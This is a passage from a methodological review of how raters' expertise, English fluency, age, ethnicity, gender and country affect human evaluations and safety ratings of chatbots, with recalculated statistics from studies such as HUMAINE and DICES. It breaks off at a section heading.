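Of the three, knowledge of the subject has the clearest effect on ratings. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred human prose to a chatbot's, while other college-educated readers slightly preferred the chatbot's. People who had rated more than 1,500 films were less satisfied with a film-recommending chatbot than people who had rated a few hundred. The evidence on language fluency is much weaker, because studies either had small groups or didn't compare them. The few tests of education level found no effect, but they were poorly suited to detecting one.

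### Years of schooling

More schooling may make people quicker to spot errors, which would lower the scores of every system that makes them. It may also make people more patient with long, formal answers, which would favour systems that write that way.

In the first version of Jones and Bergen's public Turing test, education did not predict whether people could tell a machine from a human. Many of the volunteers had postgraduate education, which left fewer people with little schooling for comparison, and their task was to spot a machine rather than judge its answers. Pei and Jurgens also found no significant difference between education levels, but their raters judged the offensiveness of Reddit comments, not AI output.

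The effect of education on ratings is hard to separate from the effect of chatbot use. Suppose that 60% of daily chatbot users prefer system B, compared with 40% of other people, whatever their schooling. If 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates use a chatbot every day, then 54% of graduates and 46% of non-graduates will prefer B. Comparing raters by education would show an eight-point gap even though schooling had no effect of its own.

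Age also complicates the comparison, because people whose highest qualification is a high school diploma can be younger than the other participants in one study and older in another. In a sample of students, such as the one Rathi and colleagues used, they are mostly people who have not graduated yet. In a sample of all adults, having only a high school diploma is more common among older people, because fewer of them went to university.

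### Training in writing

People's field of study may affect their ratings more than their years of education. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares readers who had trained for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a graduate degree in creative writing, with general readers who had also been to college. Both groups saw pairs of short passages in the style of a well-known author, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style.

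Some of the AI passages came from ordinary chatbots given only instructions and examples, and others came from a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the author's own books. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), gives results by majority vote, which can be used to calculate how often each group preferred the human passage.

| Question | Readers | Human passage preferred to ordinary chatbot's | Human passage preferred to fine-tuned model's |
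|---|---|---|---|
| Better writing | MFA-trained | 83% | 38% |
| Better writing | General | 44% | 31% |
| Closer to the author's style | MFA-trained | 72% | 19% |
| Closer to the author's style | General | 53% | 20% |

On writing quality, the ordinary chatbots lost by a wide margin among trained readers but won narrowly among general readers. Because of this rater-by-system interaction, a publisher testing such a chatbot would reach a different conclusion depending on which group it asked.

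Trained readers seem to have reacted to the chatbots' writing habits. The more strongly a passage scored as AI-written in a detection test, the less they liked it, while general readers showed little sign of this. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that had made the AI writing recognizable. Shared taste may also have contributed, since the human passages came from writers with the same kind of training as the readers who preferred them.

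The two papers differ on whether trained and general readers still disagreed after fine-tuning. By majority vote, the gap between the groups on writing quality was 6.7 percentage points and not significant. But with only 90 majority votes per group, the gap had a standard error of about 7 points. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* used statistical models to estimate the AI's chance of winning on quality at 58% with trained readers and 70% with general readers, a clearly significant difference. Most likely, both groups came to prefer the AI, but trained readers by a smaller margin.

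### How fluency could affect a rating

Raters with weaker English may miss clumsy phrases or sarcasm, and may give more credit to short, plain answers. When raters talk to the chatbot themselves, their ratings may also differ because the chatbot gives them different answers.

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to native and non-native English speakers, using more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people whose native language and level of English were recorded. The quality of the answers differed between the two groups, and non-native speakers got worse answers when the model recognised that they were not native speakers or the prompt included that information. If non-native speakers give a chatbot lower scores after using it, they may be accurately rating a worse conversation. Showing all raters the same replies removes this difference in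 quality.

### Nine speakers of South Asian languages

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model that edits another model's answers to remove insults, bias and other harmful content. The 57 participants, all employees of one multinational company, saw the same replies, each beside its edited version, and chose between the two. In one example, a user asked whether society should decide whom a person marries. The original reply was no, and it added that the user would make a terrible partner anyway. The edited version left out the insult and described marriage as a personal decision.

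Each participant judged twelve pairs, and the edited reply won 66.8% of the 684 choices. Candello and colleagues report that participants whose first language was South Asian, such as Hindi or Tamil, were 50% less likely than native English speakers to choose it.

That figure is an odds ratio of 0.5, meaning half the odds rather than half the probability. Native English speakers chose the edited reply in 272 of 396 cases (69%), which is odds of about 2.2 to 1. Half of that is 1.1 to 1, so the estimate implies that speakers of South Asian languages chose the edited reply about 52% of the time, about a quarter less often than native English speakers did.

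The South Asian group had only nine participants. If seven of them had chosen the edited reply as often as the native English speakers did, and the other two had always chosen the original, the group would have chosen the edited reply 53% of the time. Two unusual participants could therefore account for the whole gap.

Candello and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of language, location or experience on the choices overall, but this does not show that the groups agreed. If an odds ratio of 0.5 is not significant, its 95% confidence interval must include 1 (no difference) and, because such intervals are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, must also extend to 0.25 or lower. At 0.25, speakers of South Asian languages would choose the edited reply only 35% of the time. The result is compatible with both full agreement between the groups and opposite preferences. It is also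 little evidence about South Asians in general, since nine employees of one company cannot represent them.

The 24 non-native speakers chose the edited reply in 64% of cases, five points less often than native speakers. Combining them makes the group larger but less meaningful, because its subgroups leaned in opposite directions. The odds ratio was 0.7 for speakers of languages such as Spanish and French, and 1.4 for the handful who spoke other languages.

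### One significant result

Language had a significant effect on one of the four criteria. When participants judged three of the pairs for fairness, non-native speakers were reportedly 85% less likely to choose the edited reply (p = 0.0002). The abstract says that native language "significantly influenced evaluations" but doesn't mention that the overall effect was not significant.

If the 85% is also a reduction in odds, the difference between the groups is smaller than it sounds. Participants overall chose the edited reply for fairness 88% of the time, which would imply about 96% among native speakers and 78% among the others, so both groups strongly preferred it.

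The p-value is also probably too small. A standard test on those approximate percentages gives the same value, 0.0002, if it treats all 171 fairness choices as independent, but each person made three of them. The same method would also have made the South Asian gap in overall choices significant, at about 0.002, so it is unclear which test produced the overall result. The fairness result may be real, but it needs repeating with more people. Location was also significant for fairness, and where people work is hard to separate from their first language.

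Better English does not obviously explain the pattern. Many of the edited replies had long, rambling sentences and misspellings such as "trendssetters", and participants said errors like these made a reply less credible. If native speakers notice clumsy English more easily, they should have liked the edited replies less, yet they chose them more often. Perhaps non-native speakers found the rambling sentences harder to follow, or perhaps people from different countries had different views about marriage and dress. Raters' first language is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because someone who grew up speaking Tamil may have studied and worked in English for decades.

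Participants' choices depended far more on the replies than on the participants' backgrounds. Only 9% of participants chose an edited reply that answered a question about national flags by discussing employees working in shifts. Another edited reply, about disagreeing with one's parents on morality, received 98% of the choices.

### Measuring fluency with test scores

Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, measured raters' English more directly. They built chatbots that try to reply with empathy and asked students at National Taiwan University to rate the English replies. Because the students were not native speakers and might miss what a reply implied, the researchers asked in the questionnaire for their scores on the TOEFL, TOEIC or IELTS English tests.

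Of the 249 questionnaires, 87% came from people who had taken an English test. Most had taken TOEFL and averaged 97 out of 120. The few who had taken TOEIC averaged 830 out of 990, and the few who had taken IELTS averaged 7.0 out of 9. Jhan and colleagues concluded that their raters were qualified to understand the replies.

A test score has a more definite meaning than a word such as "fluent", but the students reported their own scores, and an average of 97 can include some who struggled. Jhan and colleagues do not report excluding anyone, even the 13% without a certificate. The tests also measure the English needed for study or work, which may not be enough to judge whether "That's rough" sounds sympathetic or curt.

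Jhan and colleagues also did not compare the students' test scores with their ratings, which is the larger gap. Their best chatbot averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, slightly above the 3.51 for replies written by people. In direct comparisons, students preferred the chatbot's reply 48% of the time and the human one 33% of the time, with the rest ties. Native speakers might have agreed, or they might have noticed something false in the chatbot's encouragement. Comparing the ratings of students with high and low test scores would have given a first indication of whether fluency matters, without requiring new data.

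### Why film studies ask about viewing habits

Recommending a list of famous horror films may delight a newcomer but be useless to a regular viewer who has already seen them. If researchers don't know what raters watch, they cannot tell whether a low score means that the films were unsuitable or that the rater already knew them.

Li and Tuzhilin found that curiosity about a film depends on what the viewer already knows. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' curiosity averaged 1.41 for films unlike anything they knew and 1.48 for an imagined film as similar as possible to one they had seen and loved. Curiosity was highest between these extremes, and it peaked closer to a person's usual viewing for kinds of film they knew well. Ratings of novelty, however, kept rising as films became less like what the person usually watched. Viewing habits can therefore affect answers to different questions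 about a recommendation in different ways.

Asking people how much they know is also better than having someone else guess. In *RecMind* (Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2024), pairs of people held conversations in Japanese in which a recommender suggested films to a seeker. Both then labelled the seeker's knowledge of things mentioned in the conversation as high, neutral or low. The recommender's label matched the seeker's only 53% of the time.

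### Film enthusiasts rating themselves

Kodama and colleagues also compared film enthusiasts with other people, but as recommenders rather than as judges of an AI's recommendations. For the main dataset of 1,201 conversations, they chose enthusiasts who watched at least ten films a year as recommenders. To check whether this had helped, they collected 74 more conversations with recommenders who watched fewer. After the conversations, recommenders rated how well they had recommended the film, and seekers rated how much they wanted to watch it.

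| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Enthusiast recommenders | Other recommenders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender: recommended the film well | 4.27 | 3.61 | 0.66 |
| Seeker: wants to watch the film | 4.51 | 4.47 | 0.04 |
| Recommender: enjoyed the conversation | 4.29 | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| Seeker: enjoyed the conversation | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |

Kodama and colleagues conclude that enthusiasts are likely to recommend more successfully. But while enthusiasts rated their own work much higher than other recommenders did, seekers wanted to watch both groups' films almost equally. Enthusiasts may have just been more confident. The others relied more on information from a search tool during the conversation, which may have made up for what they did not know. Kodama and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and a few unusually modest recommenders could have lowered the average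 in the smaller group.

This evidence suggests caution in interpreting people's ratings of conversations in which they were trying to perform well, because their scores may partly reflect confidence in themselves. It does not show how film enthusiasts would rate a chatbot.

### Heavy and light users of a film site

The best evidence on how film knowledge affects ratings of a chatbot comes from *Large Language Models as Conversational Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2024), a study of 160 active users of a film-recommendation website. The users asked a chatbot running on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for films in three situations: a birthday outing, a long trip, and a search for something niche. The researchers took each user's history from the site's records instead of relying on the user's memory.

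The quarter of users who had rated the most films, at least 1,522 each, scored the chatbot lower than the quarter who had rated the fewest, up to 406. On average, the heavy raters' scores were 0.66 points lower for satisfaction and 0.83 points lower for usefulness. Taken alone, those differences could mean that people who rate many films are harsher about everything.

Users also compared the chatbot with the site's usual recommender. They generally thought the usual recommender matched their interests better and offered more new films and pleasant surprises. Heavy raters favoured it on these points more strongly than light raters did. General harshness would apply to both systems, so this looks like a rater-by-system interaction that changes the size of the preference but not its direction.

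The chatbot probably served heavy raters worse, so they need not have had higher standards. It received a user's three favourite genres and at most a dozen example films, while the usual recommender could draw on more than a thousand of a heavy rater's scores. The chatbot also tended to suggest famous films. Of the 137 people who left comments, 56 complained about a lack of novelty, and one said it kept suggesting films they had already watched. A person with 1,500 ratings will have this problem more often than a person with 200.

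Even the light raters were keen film-watchers, since users had to have logged in at least 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2023 to qualify. People who rarely watch films might differ from the heavy raters more than the light raters did, or in another way. Users also volunteered without pay, and those with a particular interest in chatbots may have been more likely to take part.

In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Prolific workers how often they watched films, but did not report whether frequent viewers judged recommendations differently. Each worker discussed twelve recommendations with either one AI agent or three agents with different personalities. The study would have been a good setting for that comparison because half of the films came from the worker's preferred genres and half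 from others, so nobody received only familiar kinds of film.

The published regressions have no term for viewing frequency. Earlier use of AI for recommendations, age and gender had no significant main effect on how accurate, novel or varied people found the films. With 19 terms and only 100 people, the models could easily have missed modest effects.

### Leaving out the outsiders

*Creativity Benchmark*, a marketing study, is a weaker test of whether subject knowledge changes ratings, because only a small minority of its raters did not work in advertising or a related field. When the researchers excluded those raters, the ranking of the AI models was "essentially unchanged".

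This is a useful check on the published ranking, but it does not show that outsiders and professionals have the same preferences. Suppose outsiders cast 5% of the votes, and professionals choose model A over model B 55% of the time while outsiders choose it only 30% of the time. Model A then gets just under 54% of all votes. Removing the outsiders' votes raises its share to 55%, so A leads either way, even though the two groups disagree about which model is better.

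A direct test would rank the models using only the outsiders' votes and compare the result with the professionals' ranking. It would need many more outsiders than *Creativity Benchmark* had, because the models were so close that the best beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. The creative-writing experiment had enough general readers for this comparison, and for ordinary chatbots their preferences were the reverse of the experts'. Finch and colleagues compared chatbot developers with other raters, but had only three experts.

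## Do age, ethnicity, gender and politics change which system is preferred or judged safe?

Of these four variables, age is most clearly linked to which chatbot people prefer. In the largest study so far, chatbots' ranks differed about twice as much between age groups as between ethnic groups or supporters of different political parties, though differences in chatbot use may explain part of this. Raters in India and the United States disagree about which chatbot replies are unsafe, but findings about narrower groups, such as East Asian women, rest on a few dozen people at most. When 550 people judged what someone facing a dilemma should do, average answers were nearly the same across ages, genders and nationalities.

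### One conversation with two chatbots

In HUMAINE, an evaluation by Petrova and colleagues, participants typed each message once, and the software sent it to two anonymous chatbots. This keeps the comparison even, although an answer to one chatbot's question may make little sense in the other conversation. Afterwards, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and which chatbot was better overall.

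The 22 groups came from dividing each country's participants separately by age (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over), ethnicity, and political affiliation. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belonged to three groups and could take part once in each. Within each group, software chose pairings more often when their result was hard to predict, because those add the most information about the ranking.

The researchers pooled all the votes for the analysis. Their 119,890 judgements, at five per conversation, come from about 24,000 conversations, or just over one per participant. The statistical model has no term for individual raters, but this matters little here because few people can have voted often enough to sway a group's result.

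### From votes to a ranking for each group

The statistical model is a version of Bradley-Terry, which turns the results of pairwise comparisons into skill scores. Each chatbot has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. To predict a vote, the model adds the rater's three adjustments to each chatbot's baseline and compares the totals. The table shows an invented example for one older rater.

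| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline skill | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Adjustment for age | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.45 |
| Adjustment for ethnicity | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Adjustment for politics | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Sum of adjustments | −0.30 | +0.30 | −0.60 |

The model divides the combined adjustment by √3, so that three sets of adjustments together have about the same scale as one. That turns −0.60 into −0.35. Adding the baseline difference of +0.20 gives A an overall advantage, η, of −0.15. A tie term, ν, then helps to convert the advantage into probabilities:

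> chance that A wins = e^η ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)
>
> chance of a tie = ν ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)
>
> chance that B wins = e^−η ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)

If ν is 0.22, just under 10% of votes are ties, which is close to the real figure for the overall question. A rater with no adjustments (η = 0.20) would choose A 54% of the time and B 36%. The older rater in the table would choose A 39% of the time and B 52%, so the adjustments reverse the preference.

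The researchers estimated the skills and adjustments together, with partial pooling. All groups share one tie term, so the model cannot directly represent one group declaring more ties than another. The adjustments are also additive in the model, so being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences exactly as it shifts a Republican's.

Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the United States, the tie rate for every combination of two characteristics was within 2.0 percentage points of what their separate effects predicted. In the United Kingdom, the largest difference was 8.5 points, but some combinations were rare there. Only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so chance alone could move a 10% tie rate by about six points. The check is also indirect, because two groups can declare ties equally often while preferring different chatbots.

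### Age and the ranking

The researchers measured how much groups disagree by counting how many places each chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank, ignoring direction. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliations and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters, coming first in that age group in both countries. It also had a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots in the combined, census-weighted population. A company choosing one chatbot for everybody would have picked Gemini, but one with mostly young American customers might have preferred Magistral. Both models date from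 2025, so their ranks are of little use now, but they are a clear example of a rater-by-system interaction that changes the order.

Ranks can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate statistically, so a slight change in preference could move one past several others. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, so random changes in rank don't cancel out. But these problems affect all three comparisons, and the groups were of similar size, so they don't explain why the figure for age is about twice the others. The 2.8-place figure for age is good evidence that age matters more than politics or ethnicity in these data, though it is a poor measure of how much older and younger people's tastes differ.

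Older people also declared more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate was 12.5% among people aged 55 or over, compared with 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34. Each age band had at least 3,696 comparisons across the two countries, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

Older people are also unlikely to have a general preference for choosing ties. Ties on task performance rose with age from 32% to 39%, but ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age band. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell which chatbot is more useful. The software also chose pairings separately for each group, so it may have given older people more evenly matched chatbots. This could have contributed to the rise, although it would probably have raised ties on communication style too.

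### Age, or something that comes with it

The statistical model adjusts for ethnicity and politics but omits chatbot use, education and gender, so it cannot separate their effects from that of age. If younger participants used chatbots more, Magistral's popularity among them could reflect their experience with chatbots rather than their age. In that case, daily users in their sixties would rank the chatbots much as daily users in their twenties do. Researchers could check this by adding one question about chatbot use.

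Topic choice is another possible cause. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the conversations by topic, and found that 12.9% were about health, 8.8% about sport and 8.1% about technology. If older people asked more about health, and Gemini gave better health answers, its rank would rise with age even if everybody judged health answers the same way. Comparing age groups within each topic would test this, and the researchers have released the data needed. Participants could also see which chatbot replied faster, and younger people may care more about speed.

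Recruiting everyone through Prolific may have made the age gap look smaller than it is, because a 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more comfortable with software than most people that age. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result, so the finding would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated the study with participants from elsewhere and recorded their chatbot use.

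### Which conversations count as unsafe

Votes on ordinary conversations reveal little about safety. HUMAINE participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on the trust and safety question, perhaps because a chatbot seldom has a chance to do anything dangerous when the subject is cooking or football. Safety researchers therefore often use conversations in which someone tried to provoke the chatbot into a bad answer.

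Aroyo and colleagues used 350 such conversations for DICES-350, one part of DICES. Raters living in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. The researchers counted a "yes" to any question as an overall judgement of "unsafe". Among the 104 raters who passed the quality checks, just over 60% of overall judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

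Under this rule, small differences in how often raters say "yes" can become large differences in how often they call a conversation unsafe. Suppose one rater says "yes" to each of 16 questions 2% of the time and another 4% of the time, independently of their other answers. The first would call 28% of conversations unsafe and the second 48%.

The quality checks also changed the mix of raters, removing 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. A rater who marks everything "safe" may be careless or may sincerely find nothing wrong, and removing sincere raters would narrow the range of opinion. Publishing the gap between men and women both with and without the 19 excluded raters would show whether the checks affected it.

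To illustrate disagreement between groups, Homan and colleagues chose a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Seventy per cent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching in the United States offers an obvious explanation. However, the gap is 2.5 times its standard error, and among 350 conversations about four would show a gap this large by chance.

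Rater leniency matters more in safety judgments than in rankings, because safety decisions often depend on a threshold. If a company blocks any reply that most raters call unsafe, it will block more replies with a stricter panel.

### Ethnicity and gender in combination

For their multilevel analysis, Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with DICES-990, a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States. They estimated the gap between women and men among White raters, and then how much the gap in each other ethnic group differed from it. The gaps are measured on the model's hidden scale of concern, where one unit is the standard deviation of the random variation in single judgements. The table shows the results for six groups. A positive gap means women were more likely than men to see a conversation as unsafe.

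| Ethnic group | Raters | Women minus men | Departure from the gap among White raters | 95% interval for the departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | +0.24 | – | – |
| East Asian | 24 | −0.52 | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| South Asian | 46 | +0.69 | +0.45 | −0.14 to +1.04 |
| Black | 30 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −1.02 to +0.45 |
| Latine | 36 | +0.21 | −0.03 | −0.67 to +0.63 |
| Indigenous | 10 | +0.37 | +0.13 | −1.08 to +1.33 |

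These differences are large if they are real. If men in each group would call a conversation unsafe 20% of the time, the estimates imply that White women would do so 27% of the time, South Asian women 44% and East Asian women 9%.

Only the departure for East Asian raters has an interval that excludes zero, and that estimate depends on just 24 people, women and men combined. The model has 49 terms that combine ethnicity with gender, age, education or phase of data collection. Even if none of these effects existed, about two of the intervals would exclude zero by chance. The researchers found nearly the same figure for East Asian women when they used only the 656 conversations with expert severity ratings, but this is not independent confirmation because the raters were the same people.

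Homan and colleagues mislabel their results as odds ratios, because their model measures effects in standard deviations, not log odds. These results include 0.465 for East Asian women and 2.6 for the seven raters in the "Other" category. Both figures describe departures in the table, not comparisons with White men. The 0.465 therefore does not show that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, as the paper concludes.

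Ethnicity also had an effect in a simpler version of the model without combinations. South Asian raters were about 1.1 units more concerned than White raters, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.5. Much of this came from the last phase of data collection. The estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 11% in the first phase to 63% in the last, compared with 7% to 13% for White raters. The last phase had more dangerous conversations, but it also had new raters. At most 21 of the new raters who passed the quality checks were Asian of any origin, so a few strict raters could account for much of the rise.

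### An age effect that looks too certain

Homan and colleagues describe age as a strong predictor of safety ratings. Their estimates and discussion show that older raters called fewer conversations unsafe, although one passage of their results states the opposite. In the simpler model, the oldest group was about 0.57 units less concerned than the youngest, Generation Z. If Generation Z raters called a conversation unsafe 30% of the time, the oldest group would do so about 14% of the time.

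The margin of error on this estimate, about ±0.14, is too narrow for the number of raters. Raters' personal baselines had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so comparing 64 people with 117 should give a margin of at least ±0.27. The same calculation gives roughly the published margin for gender, so the problem seems specific to age.

A likely reason is that a couple of raters appear in two age groups. The three age groups add up to 254 people, but there were only 252 raters, and some took part in more than one phase. If a rater's recorded age group changed, the model would treat changes in that person's hundreds of ratings as precise evidence about age. The effect may still be real, but the estimate could depend heavily on two people.

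### India and the United States

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the 990 conversations, compared raters by country and by the platform that supplied them. About 40 of the 96 raters answered 24 safety questions about each conversation. The study measured how often two raters from the same group gave different answers about the same conversation. The table converts the results into the average number of questions, out of 24, on which two such raters differed.

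| Country | Women, larger pool | Men, larger pool | Women, smaller pool | Men, smaller pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| India | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

Indian raters differed from each other more than American raters did in all four columns, so no single group produced the gap between the countries. The evidence for a gap between men and women is weaker. Men differed from each other more than women did overall, but in the United States the amount of variation was almost the same for both. Most of the difference came from Indian men in the smaller pool, which had only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined.

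The abstract also reports significant differences between platforms, but the results section reports no statistically significant differences between the two pools. That result does not settle whether the platforms differ, because one pool had only 24 people.

These figures measure how much raters agreed, not how strict they were. Raters who hardly ever answer "unsafe" will agree with each other on most questions, so Americans could have agreed more simply because they gave that answer less often.

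A later reanalysis supports that explanation. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for conversations that a majority in one country would probably call unsafe and a majority in the other safe. They found 130 among the 990, with Indian raters objecting in 107 and American raters in the other 23. Knowing a rater's country also improved predictions of the ratings after the researchers had allowed for age, gender and ethnicity.

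Much of the disagreement was over borderline cases. "Probably" meant a probability above 50%. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the share of such items across the datasets they studied fell from roughly 10% to about 3%.

Some disagreement between raters also comes from individual raters answering inconsistently, so attributing all of it to their backgrounds overstates how much background matters. In the earlier study, each rater answered roughly 10,300 questions per round, and nineteen people took part in both rounds, four months apart. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers in the second round, and one changed 3,199, or at least three in ten.

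### Similar averages among 550 raters

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much smaller differences between groups. They wrote 2,262 dilemmas of the kind that people bring to a chatbot, each with one action that expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and one that went against it. Ten people judged each dilemma, drawn from a pool of 550 living mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. In one dilemma, a traveller had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland without checking savings or work dates, and all ten said to wait.

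On average across the empathy dilemmas, Americans, English people and people of other nationalities all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on every trait. Age groups differed most on empathy. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for the other age groups. The youngest group gave 1,166 empathy ratings, but these probably came from only about 85 people, so a few unusually empathetic people could have produced the gap.

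The groups may have disagreed about particular dilemmas despite these similar averages. If younger people would confront a colleague who spreads lies but stay quiet when a restaurant brings the wrong dish, and older people would do the opposite, both groups would have the same average for assertiveness while disagreeing on both dilemmas. The researchers wrote some dilemmas to favour each action, which makes averages near the middle likely in any group. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to compare groups one dilemma at a time.

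The study also does not address ethnicity or politics, and its raters chose between actions rather than chatbots. It is compatible with HUMAINE because people of different ages could want the same advice but prefer to get it from different chatbots.

### Does contested content widen the gaps?

Demographic groups may differ most on contested content. No fact settles whether a joke about religion is acceptable, so raters rely on their own standards, and people who have been the target of an insult may recognise it sooner than others.

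Part of any such pattern would come from how attitudes convert to percentages. If one group is half a unit more concerned than another on the hidden scale, and the less concerned group calls a conversation unsafe 5% of the time, the more concerned group will do so about 13% of the time. If the less concerned group's rate is 50%, the other group's will be 69%. The gap grows from 8 points to 19 although the difference in attitude is the same, so a fair test has to compare groups on the hidden scale, not in percentages.

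Homan and colleagues tested whether differences between demographic groups depended on how harmful experts rated each conversation. As conversations went from benign to extreme, the chance that an Indigenous woman would call one unsafe rose from 20% to 53%, while for White women it rose by 11 points. The difference remained on the model's latent scale, and the model let sensitivity to harm vary between raters, as a sound test of an interaction requires. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. Black and East Asian raters responded to severity much as White raters did, with narrow intervals around zero for the differences. Severity is also an imperfect measure of controversy, since people may agree about the most extreme conversations and disagree about those in the middle.

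*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* covers safety ratings of AI-generated images by 630 raters in 30 groups that combine age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed in how severe they thought the harm was, and the size of the difference depended on the type of violation. The pattern also differed from earlier findings about text, so a gap found in chatbot conversations may not carry over to images.

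For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a similarly diverse pool of raters judged images from 1,000 prompts. When Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the dataset, age, gender and ethnicity together improved predictions of the ratings. Adding the raters' cultural region did not improve them further, although it did help in DICES-990. Many of the image raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, whatever their origins, which may have made their standards more alike.

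Demographic groups can differ even when the content isn't contested. HUMAINE's age differences arose in conversations that people had chosen themselves, 71.5% of which were requests for information. Individuals can also disagree without their demographic groups disagreeing. About a quarter of the 990 DICES conversations divided raters almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", but an even split can occur within every group as easily as between groups.

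## How well does background predict one rater's judgements?

A rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education barely help to predict how that person will judge a particular text. A sample of their earlier ratings helps much more. When researchers give a language model a rater's demographics and ask it to answer as that person would, it often exaggerates the differences between groups or gets them backwards. Groups can still differ on average even when their members' ratings mostly overlap. Most of this evidence concerns how offensive or polite people find human-written text, and only a few experiments tested judgements of AI systems.

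### Two averages and many individuals

Suppose two groups of equal size rate the same reply from 1 to 5. The first group's average is 2.8 and the second's is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group. A large study would easily detect the 0.4-point gap, but group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in ratings (0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 1.0²) = 0.038).

Guessing 3.0 for every rater gives a typical error of 1.02 points, and guessing each rater's group average only reduces it to 1.00. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the second group will rate the reply higher than a random member of the first about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

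The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on toxic language. White raters may on average be more likely to call African-American English toxic, but that does not mean every White rater is.

### Adding demographics to a model of each rater

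Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics improve predictions of individual raters' judgements. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The ratings came from 5,002 people in the United States, who had each rated about 22 comments on average. The researchers converted the ratings to "toxic" or "non-toxic".

In the basic model, a language model shared by all raters turned each comment into numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater used them to predict that person's label. The researchers then added a layer for each demographic group, such as people aged 25 to 34. In a control version, they kept these layers but shuffled the raters among the groups. If the extra layers helped only because they made the model bigger, the shuffled version would improve just as much.

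The table shows some of the results as macro F1 scores, which account for both missed labels and false alarms. A perfect model scores 100, and one that labels every comment toxic scores about 41. Different groups rated different comments, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Group | Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
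| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Ages 18–24 | 489 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Ages 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Doctorate | 51 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

Real groups gave no statistically significant improvement over either alternative. The larger gains were in small groups, where scores also varied most between runs. Among people aged 18 to 24, the group layers raised the model's score by a point, but the score rose just as much when the groups were meaningless.

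This test made it hard for demographics to improve the predictions, because the basic model had already learned from about 17 of each person's own ratings. If a young rater tends to tolerate insults, the model can learn that from her ratings without being given her age. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little when some of a person's ratings are already available, but not whether they help predict the judgements of someone whose ratings were not in the training data.

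### Familiar raters and new ones

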